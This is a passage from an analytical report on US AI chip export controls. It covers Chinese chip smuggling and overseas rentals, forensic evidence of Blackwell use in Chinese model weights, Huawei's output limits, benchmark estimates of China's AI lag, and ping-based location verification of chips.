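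UA.News also reports an Epoch estimate that about 2 million advanced chips reached China covertly in 2024 and 2025, but Epoch's median is 466,000 and the top of its range is about 1.1 million. The short seller Culper has claimed that Chinese demand, through smuggling or foreign data centers, accounts for a significant share of Nvidia's revenue. Culper profits if Nvidia's share price falls, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

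Smuggling grew from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, by Epoch's median estimates, and prosecutors have since brought more cases. In October 2026 they accused the owner of a California server business of sending China more than $300 million worth of servers, according to *5G CATS* (2026). Arrests may have reduced smuggling, but there is no good estimate yet for 2026.

Without smuggling, China would have had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 instead of nearly 1.9 million. In the lag formula, that difference amounts to about two months of lag when g is 15 and about five months when g is 3. Losing the smuggled chips would matter more to a company that depends on them for its best model.

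### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The largest known example is 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance's use, which the Wall Street Journal valued at more than $2.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*. Together they have the computing power of about 90,000 H100s, slightly more than all of Horinger had in August 2026. Tencent has made a deal with the American company Oracle. In July 2026, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300s in Thailand.

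The known deals set only a minimum, because data centers do not have to disclose their customers. Much of this rental takes place in Malaysia, and the country's chip imports suggest a rough ceiling for the amount there. UA.News cites an Epoch estimate that about 275,000 Nvidia accelerators entered Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, though some served other customers and others may have gone on to China. If all of them were Blackwell chips rented by Chinese companies, they would add nearly 700,000 H100-equivalents.

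Chinese companies value this capacity. When BIS announced its remote-access rule in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China".

### What the models' weights reveal about their chips

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a group called Unemployment Labs, reported that the published weights of six recent Chinese models contained evidence of the use of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The models came from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group.

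Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers generated from one starting number, called a seed. It divides the work among the chip's processing units, so the position of each number depends on how many units the chip has. The H100 and H200 have 132, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives DePue's simplified example, in which one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but would fill positions 1, 41 and 81 if there were only 40 workers. Training later changes most of the numbers but leaves a few untouched, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training text.

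DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers, then tested some of his results on real chips. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an H100 reproduced none. The result was the reverse for the older DeepSeek-V3, with the H100 matching all 57,344 surviving values, according to the Russian-language report *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). The method also gave the right answer for 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

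This is very strong evidence that DeepSeek created V4-Flash's starting numbers on a Blackwell chip. AMD's MI300X can reproduce the Blackwell layout if its owner switches off about half of its units, but Nvidia and AMD chips round some numbers differently, and V4-Flash's numbers matched Nvidia's rounding. DePue could not use rounding to rule out AMD for the other five models, but he considers AMD very unlikely because every chip involved would have needed the same unusual setting.

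The evidence that the models were also trained on Blackwell chips is good but weaker, because developers can create the starting numbers on one kind of chip and train on another, though they have little reason to. Unemployment Labs wrote that its finding "supports, without proving" the conclusion that Blackwell chips were used for training, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. One of the six models, Kimi K3.1-Pro, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it may have inherited the trace from Kimi K3.

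The study provides almost no evidence of smuggling, because the weights do not show where the chips were or who owned them. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* noted that renting Blackwell chips abroad did not appear to be illegal at the time. Outside checks have been limited. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he has not named them. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese account, says no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

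DePue estimated that the five largest training runs would together have needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips, including 4,500 for Kimi K3. These estimates are uncertain, and his range for V4-Flash alone is 250 to 4,500 chips. The 12,000 chips have about as much computing power as 30,000 H100s, which is less than 2% of China's total at the end of 2025. A developer can therefore train a leading Chinese model with a very small share of the country's chips, if it can get enough of the best ones in one place. The newest models DePue checked from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still showed signs of the older Hopper chips, some of which Chinese companies could buy legally.

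### Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI expects it to ship about 1.5 million in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will ship an estimated 5.9 million chips that year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore supply less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the end of Epoch's range most favorable to Huawei.

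SMIC's factories are one limit on China's computing power. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips. SemiAnalysis found that many of SMIC's large AI processors had defects, so SMIC gave most of its advanced capacity to smaller phone chips. Huawei shrank the two processors in its new Ascend 950 from about 665 to 400 square millimeters each, probably because a smaller processor is less likely to contain a defect. The 950 does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100.

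High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit. Epoch estimates that Huawei's 2026 output depends on four supplies of memory:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |

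The chips with foreign memory provide more than 40% of the year's computing power. Those with Chinese high-bandwidth memory provide only about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch thinks Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if the company had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. Smuggling could raise that, but even ten times as much memory as China makes for Huawei in 2028 would bring it only to about 11%. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, but Chinese memory production is growing fast, and Epoch expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. By then, Huawei's weak processors will be a larger problem than its memory supply.

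A small share of Nvidia's output can be a lot of computing power. If Nvidia's output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, 1% of it in 2028 would equal about 1.4 million H100s, well above Huawei's whole output in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations overstates the gap when it argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. A hundredfold increase on Epoch's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia ships this year.

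Poor software reduces what Huawei's chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI studied Chinese job advertisements and concluded that developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely to pre-train large models. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek, for example, wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for inference at a data center in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, so the data center's schedule depends on Huawei's production.

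### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

ITIF and other critics argue that the controls strengthen Huawei by giving it the customers that Nvidia loses. The market has moved in the direction they predicted. In May 2025, TrendForce's *Geopolitical Tensions Fuel a Wave of AI Chip Independence* forecast that imported chips would fall from 63% to 42% of the Chinese market for AI servers in a year, while Chinese chips would rise to 40%. Liang and Li write in *China's AI chip swarm hits mass scale* that the controls are accelerating the shift and that more than a dozen Chinese brands now compete. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, Huang called DeepSeek's turn to Huawei a "horrible outcome" for America.

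However, the domestic share of the market also rises when imports fall, even if Chinese factories make no more chips than before. Huawei's output rose by about 59% in 2025, but much of that growth came from foreign processors and memory that it had stockpiled, so the increase is weak evidence of growth at Chinese factories. Measured in computing power, Huawei's output will grow by roughly half in 2026, compared with a worldwide rate of 2.5-fold a year. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported that a Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. That claim is hard to reconcile with these figures.

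Defenders of the controls reply that restrictions on chipmaking tools and memory hold down Chinese output however many customers Huawei has. The evidence supports them for the next few years. Huawei is short of memory and has raised its prices, which suggests it can already sell every advanced chip it makes. If so, blocking Nvidia's sales mostly raises the price of Huawei's Ascend chips and does little to increase the number made. Selling China more H200s would likewise do little to reduce Huawei's output.

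ITIF's argument is stronger over a longer period. Higher prices give Huawei and its suppliers more money to invest, and a secure home market makes it less risky to build a factory that will take years to pay for itself. Developers who have to use Ascends also help fix the software. Epoch doubts that Chinese lithography machines able to replace ASML's will arrive before 2030. Huawei plans to introduce its first Ascend with stacked layers of circuits in 2030, which would let it pack in more transistors without those machines. If both the machines and the stacked design succeed, the controls on chipmaking tools will become much less effective, and Huawei will have had several years of protected sales to prepare.

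## Comparisons of models: how far Chinese developers trail

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The lag has varied from four to 14 months, and every top-ranked model in that time has been American. Other measurements from 2026 range from near parity to a lag of about nine months, depending on the tests. It is much harder to establish how much of the lag the export controls caused.

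### How researchers measure the lag

To measure a lag in months, researchers need one scale of ability for all models and a record of when the leader reached each score. At the end of 2025, the highest American score in Epoch's table was 154.0, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest Chinese score was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the 8.7-point gap equals about seven and a half months of progress. But Epoch's interval for Qwen3-Max is wide, from 139.8 to 153.2, so the model could be anywhere from less than a month to a year behind.

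The same index can also give two different lags. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. They trailed by an average of eight points, which would take seven months to gain at the usual rate of improvement. American scores rise in jumps, so a Chinese model can match an American one from four months ago and still be eight points behind one released last week. The shorter figure is more useful for estimating when a dangerous ability will spread, and the longer one for judging how far ahead the leader is.

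The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, borrowed its method from school examinations. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the model's chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed like GPT-5 and was about eight months behind. It fitted a formula to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, giving equal weight to five fields. The formula puts a model's ability and a task's difficulty on the same scale, and a model succeeds half the time when the two are equal. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 would complete about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro had an even chance.

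In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models only two months old. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warned that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and CAISI does belong to the same department as the agency that enforces the chip controls. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on one of them. Its estimate of the current lag is therefore more reliable than its claim that the gap has been widening. An index by the company Artificial Analysis instead showed a roughly constant gap up to the same date.

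### Which tests favor which side

CAISI's results varied greatly from test to test.

| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 44% |
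| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% |
| Cyberattack skills | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% |

The large gaps are all on tests that DeepSeek left out of its own report. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used also have unpublished tasks, so developers could not easily prepare for them. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, it is standard practice across the industry for companies to buy training data for the tests on which they are behind. This practice would explain DeepSeek's uneven scores only if Chinese developers rely on it more than American ones do.

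Some gaps are small because the tests are too easy. On GPQA-Diamond, V4 Pro was only six percentage points behind, but it made two and a half times as many errors. The same problem affects gaps reported as percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7% in March. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. Converting any of these percentages into months requires knowing how fast scores on that measure rise.

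Chinese models have done especially well at everyday programming. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, was the first Chinese model to lead Arena's coding ranking, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Moonshot chose those tests, but Artificial Analysis also ranked the model third in the world.

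The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyberattack skills. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compared two Chinese models with earlier American ones on 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, made by Zhipu (also called Z.ai), performed like American models released four months before it, and V4 Pro like one released five months before. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind on that exercise. AISI therefore put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. In separate tests by CAISI, GLM-5.2's cyber skills also matched those of an American model from four months earlier.

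A lower price can partly make up for a lag, because an attacker can afford more attempts. AISI estimated that a long attack on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far.

### Has the gap widened since the strongest American models of 2026?

AISI's four-to-seven-month range comes from comparisons with models released before April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. AISI cautioned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar gains.

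Kimi K3 had not repeated them by July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most capable American models, tested with their safeguards off, used an average of 20 of the flaws to gain full control of the program, while K3 did not gain full control with any of them. In the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts, so it is already dangerous to small, badly defended networks. The assessment covers few tests and does not estimate the lag in months.

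The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why K3 did so much worse here than on general rankings. This is plausible because American companies block many requests for working attacks, so a rival collecting answers from their public models would get plenty of ordinary code but few good examples of exploits.

The general rankings also moved in America's favor. K3 fell from third place in July to ninth by September as American companies released new models (The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). In August, K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 each scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind Claude Opus 5 (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). By late November the American lead was 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 (Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

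Most of that apparent change may come from Artificial Analysis having revised its index in the meantime. It added tests, such as one for false statements, on which Chinese models do worse. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, yet it scored 13 points lower on the new scale than K3 had on the old one.

Estimates of the gap in months changed less. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the lag could grow to nine. The gap has probably widened since July, but it was unusually narrow then, and has mostly returned to about its average since 2023. The American lead in cyberattack skills is much larger.

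### The compute ratio that a seven-month lag implies

Solving the lag formula for the leader's advantage in effective compute gives r = g^τ, where τ is the lag in years. With g at 15, a seven-month lag implies a ratio of 15^(7/12), or about 4.9.

| Measured lag | Implied ratio if g = 3 | If g = 15 | If g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 7 months | 1.9 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| 9 months | 2.3 | 7.6 | 13 |
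| 14 months | 3.6 | 24 | 53 |

Judging by chip counts, the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. That ratio is fairly close to 4.9, and the two almost agree if g is 30. But g is so uncertain that the match only weakly supports the formula. If g were 3, the lag predicted from chip counts would be three times as long as the one Epoch measured.

National totals are also a poor guide to how much compute one developer has. Epoch's estimates for individual models show a much larger difference. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and three months later Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, trained with about 4.2 × 10²⁴. That 16-fold difference would mean a lag of about a year at a g of 15. xAI's Grok 4 used an estimated 120 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking but scored only 2.4 points higher. Epoch labels both American figures speculative,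 but Chinese developers seem to trail by less than their training compute would suggest.

Copying is one likely reason the lag is shorter than the compute shortage would suggest. If distillation and published methods cut the compute a follower needs to a third, a 16-fold shortage has the effect of about a fivefold one, which is close to what a seven-month lag implies. Renting chips abroad and concentrating on fewer training runs would also shorten the lag, while idle data centers and poor software would lengthen it.

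### How much of the lag did the controls cause?

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. Epoch's seven-month average starts in 2023, after the first rules of October 2022, so it includes no data from before the controls for comparison.

Differences in spending could explain most of the lag. Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Microsoft's spending that year was about 4.5 times Alibaba's planned yearly average. If both companies paid the same price for compute, that ratio would produce a lag of nearly seven months at a g of 15, even without export controls.

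Suppose Chinese developers would have been 4.5-fold behind in compute without the controls and are sevenfold behind with them. The controls would then account for about two months of lag if g is 15, or about five months if g is 3. This is a rough illustration, since it uses one pair of companies to represent two countries. It may understate the effect of the controls, because a company that cannot buy the best chips has less reason to budget for them.

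A late start may also have contributed to the lag. DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023, more than seven years after OpenAI. Any lag due to inexperience should shrink as their teams learn. A shortage of talent is a weaker explanation. Chan notes that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, though some of them work in the United States.

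Other factors shorten the lag and so hide the effect of the controls. Chan lists efficient methods, smuggling, overseas chips and distillation as likely reasons why Chinese developers stay close. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. Without these factors, the same export rules might have produced a much longer lag. The narrowing of the lag that AISI measured between 2025 and mid-2026 is therefore poor evidence that chips matter little. Smuggled supply roughly tripled in 2025, so China's chip shortage was less severe than the rules were meant to make it.

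### What Chinese developers say about chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is evidence against the spending explanation, at least for DeepSeek. Liang had little political reason to exaggerate the controls' effect, because Chinese officials like to present them as a failure, though a founder may prefer to blame a foreign government for his difficulties. He did not say how many months the controls had set DeepSeek back.

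After the US government restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, a person familiar with Moonshot said in a Reuters report that the company prefers to rent its training chips from overseas providers (published by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). If it loses access to those providers entirely, Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from its usual six months to 12 or more, because capacity inside China could not make up the difference. Kimi K4 could then slip to the middle of 2027. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad had been decisive for developing K3.

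If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would advance at half its former speed. Each year, it would fall another six months behind a leader that did not slow down. The forecast is anonymous and assumes a complete cutoff, but the rule allows small rentals and lets BIS license larger ones.

Zhipu's difficulties point to a different cause, American companies' better defenses against distillation. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to reduced access to chips, but Reuters' source blamed it partly on these defenses and said the new chip rule could cause further delay. The rule was only days old and existing data centers still had time to get licenses, so it can hardly explain why Zhipu was already late. According to the same Reuters report, Moonshot has also had trouble obtaining answers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models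 and has turned to Google's and Meta's. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance and credits its own changes to the model's design.

### Models said to be trained on Chinese chips

If a Chinese developer could train a leading model on domestic chips, restrictions on Nvidia chips would matter much less. The best-known claim of this kind is that Zhipu built GLM-5 entirely on Chinese hardware, which MacCarthy cited in his case for looser controls. But the newest Zhipu model in Will DePue's study of model weights still showed traces of Nvidia's Hopper chips. The claim and the finding can both be true if Zhipu used different chips for different models, or if it generated the initial weights on Nvidia chips and then trained the model on Huawei chips.

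Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is rewriting its software for Huawei's Ascend chips. Yet there are signs that DeepSeek used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for V4-Flash, and it wants to use its large order of Ascends for inference. Moonshot only plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, which suggests that it does not yet depend on those processors.

Chinese developers will still be at a disadvantage with Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT. It will do 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 does at least 35,000 trillion and reads its memory about five times as fast. A developer could link many Ascends together, but Huawei makes too few for that to be easy. Training on Chinese chips is probably possible, but there is little evidence that a developer using only those chips could stay within seven months of the leaders.

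### Chris Miller's verdict of 2025

Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, concluded in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, July 2025) that restrictions on chipmaking tools had badly held back China's chip industry, but that the chip controls "have not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality". He thought the chip controls might have made it harder for Chinese companies to serve large numbers of users.

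Miller compares China's chipmaking industry with what it might have become. SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019 if Washington had not persuaded the Netherlands to block the sale. He thinks SMIC would then have bought many more with government support and become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. In his view, Western rivals would have invested less because they would have expected SMIC to drive down prices.

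Evidence since then supports him. Huawei shipped about four times as many AI chips in 2025 as the official estimate of 200,000 that he cited, but many of them contained processors made by TSMC, which is consistent with his account. Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. The daily limits that DeepSeek imposed in November 2026 also fit his suggestion about deployment.

His conclusion about models is less well supported, because he did not make the same comparison with a world without controls. He relied mainly on test scores, which showed Chinese models close behind American ones. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have caught up or taken the lead, so a small gap does not mean that the controls had a small effect. Chan, who had nine more months of evidence, judged that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making large amounts of compute harder to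 get, even though Chinese developers stayed close.

Miller was also judging controls that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad, and he described enforcement as much less effective than most observers had expected. If the reports about K3 are right, one of the models that best supports his conclusion depended on chips that the rules were meant to keep from China. The November rule may offer a better test. If BIS refuses most licenses and Chinese releases slow in 2027, his conclusion will apply only to the earlier, looser controls. Even then, researchers will have trouble separating the rule's effect from that of defenses against distillation, which American companies strengthened at about the same time.

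## Engineering studies: what chips can be made to verify

An exporter knows where it shipped a chip, but not necessarily where the chip is a year later. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise explains that the supply chain makes chips hard to track. American companies design most of the chips, but factories abroad make them. A chip may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale gives someone a chance to divert it.

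To find diverted chips, BIS relies on trade and license records, intelligence, tips, company disclosures and visits to buyers abroad. Outside researchers can sometimes trace shipments afterwards. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used trade and company data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, roughly half a percent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), but investigators have to suspect a shipment before they can hide a tracker in it.

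Technical security measures would let BIS or the chipmaker check chips after the sale. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated how close 20 measures were to practical use, based on published studies and taking the more cautious view where they disagreed. The main ones that bear on export controls are:

| Measure | What it can establish | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | New hardware needed? |
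|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | The chips were there on the day of the visit | Usable now | No |
| Location verification by signal delay | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | Near-term | Not for chips such as the H100 |
| Usage metering on the chip | How much computing the chip has done | Needs research and development | Yes, for a meter the owner cannot alter |
| Renewable operating licenses | The chip works fully only while someone authorizes it | Needs research and development | Yes, for strong security |
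| Programmable guarantees | The chip's work has followed stated rules | Needs research and development | Yes |

### Inspections and company statements

An inspector can visit a data center and compare its chips with the export records. Checking a random sample is often enough. If 10% of the recorded chips are missing and the inspector asks to see 30 chosen at random, the chance that at least one of the 30 is missing is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

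Inspections take a lot of labor and show only which chips were present at the time, not where missing ones went. Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed left about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, and no outsider has established where they are.

Companies can save on travel by inspecting sites over video, asking owners to mail in chips or using inventory software. CSET's researchers judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only on-site inspection and one kind of location verification met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, Tavenner reports.

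The cheapest check is a signed statement from the buyer. It depends on the buyer's honesty, although prosecutors can bring charges over a false statement. Background checks can make such statements more reliable. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends automated checks of customers' supply chains to uncover hidden owners. These checks could help with buyers whose chips are in a known location, such as the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

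### Locating a chip by the speed of light

In 2025, Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* reported that GPS is impractical inside data centers and that American officials were considering using signal delays to locate chips instead. In this method, often called ping-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the server measures how long the reply took.

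No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to make the trip twice, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance d from the server in kilometers can be at most:

d = 300 × t / 2 = 150 × t

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. If that server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China, because the nearest part of the mainland is about 2,200 km away. Even the Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away.

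| Reply time | Greatest possible distance | What a server in Singapore can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | The chip is in Singapore or close by |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | The chip is not in mainland China or Hainan |
| 15 milliseconds | 2,250 km | The chip could be in Hainan or the far south of Yunnan |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | The chip could be in much of southern China |

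Network delays loosen this limit. Light travels through glass fiber at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and every router adds delay. Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, connects to the server through 450 km of cable. The signal's round trip through the cable takes 4.5 milliseconds, and the equipment adds another two. The total of 6.5 milliseconds gives a limit of 975 km, over three times the true distance but still short of China. If a busy network raised the total to 20 milliseconds, the server could no longer rule out that the chip was in southern China.

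Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is where it should be, while a slow reply is only a reason to investigate. To reduce the effect of delays, the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. Chipmakers can also use more servers; *The Chip Security Act*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes a network of a dozen or more, where the chip must be within the distance limit set by each one.

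CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At 150 km per millisecond, that allows only 0.2 milliseconds of unexplained delay. Chips in Malaysia and Singapore don't need to be located that accurately, but verification is harder in countries that border China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to show that a chip had not crossed the border.

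The method also works only when a chip is switched on and connected. IAPS says it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and suggests using it as a first check, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Data centers that stay off the internet for security would need inspections anyway. Chips sold together could also check that they are still together. An engineer explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that this would reveal if part of a shipment had been split off, but not whether the whole group had moved.

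### Trials and costs

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024, concluded that developers could soon build location verification in software. Ansari cites its estimate that this would take several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years, with $1 million being about the price of 37 H200s. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, existing chips have the necessary communication hardware, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update. An update could in principle also reach chips that Nvidia has already sold, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

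The trials so far have been encouraging but limited. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. Google's parent, Alphabet, uses something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centers, according to sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. A company that tracks its own chips has no reason to cheat, so Alphabet's experience is better evidence on whether the method can run at scale than on whether it would catch smugglers. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* tested a way to recognize each GPU by traits of its hardware instead of a stored key. It identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

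Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is the largest commercial example. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 to help customers monitor their chips, and confirmed to Reuters that it could indicate which country the chips were in. Nvidia now says that the tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs and will verify their identity and location for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also plans to check customers' sites after delivery. But 100,000 GPUs is less than 2% of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia will ship this year. The new requirement applies only to some foreign cloud companies, and Nvidia has not said when it will start.

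CSET's cost comparison, published in September 2026, gives the best evidence for choosing between methods. CSET used more than 10 million simulated scenarios to estimate each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. On-site inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than location checks. CSET recommends combining location checks with a small number of inspections. The comparison does not predict how much smuggling either method would prevent, and Tavenner quotes Feldgoise as saying this is unknowable.

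The Chip Security Act would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) expected it to add the work of ten full-time employees at BIS, at a cost of $12 million between 2026 and 2031. That is the price of about 440 H200s, so stopping one medium-sized shipment could block chips worth as much as the government would spend. The estimate excludes spending by chipmakers and data centers.

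### "Potentially infeasible"

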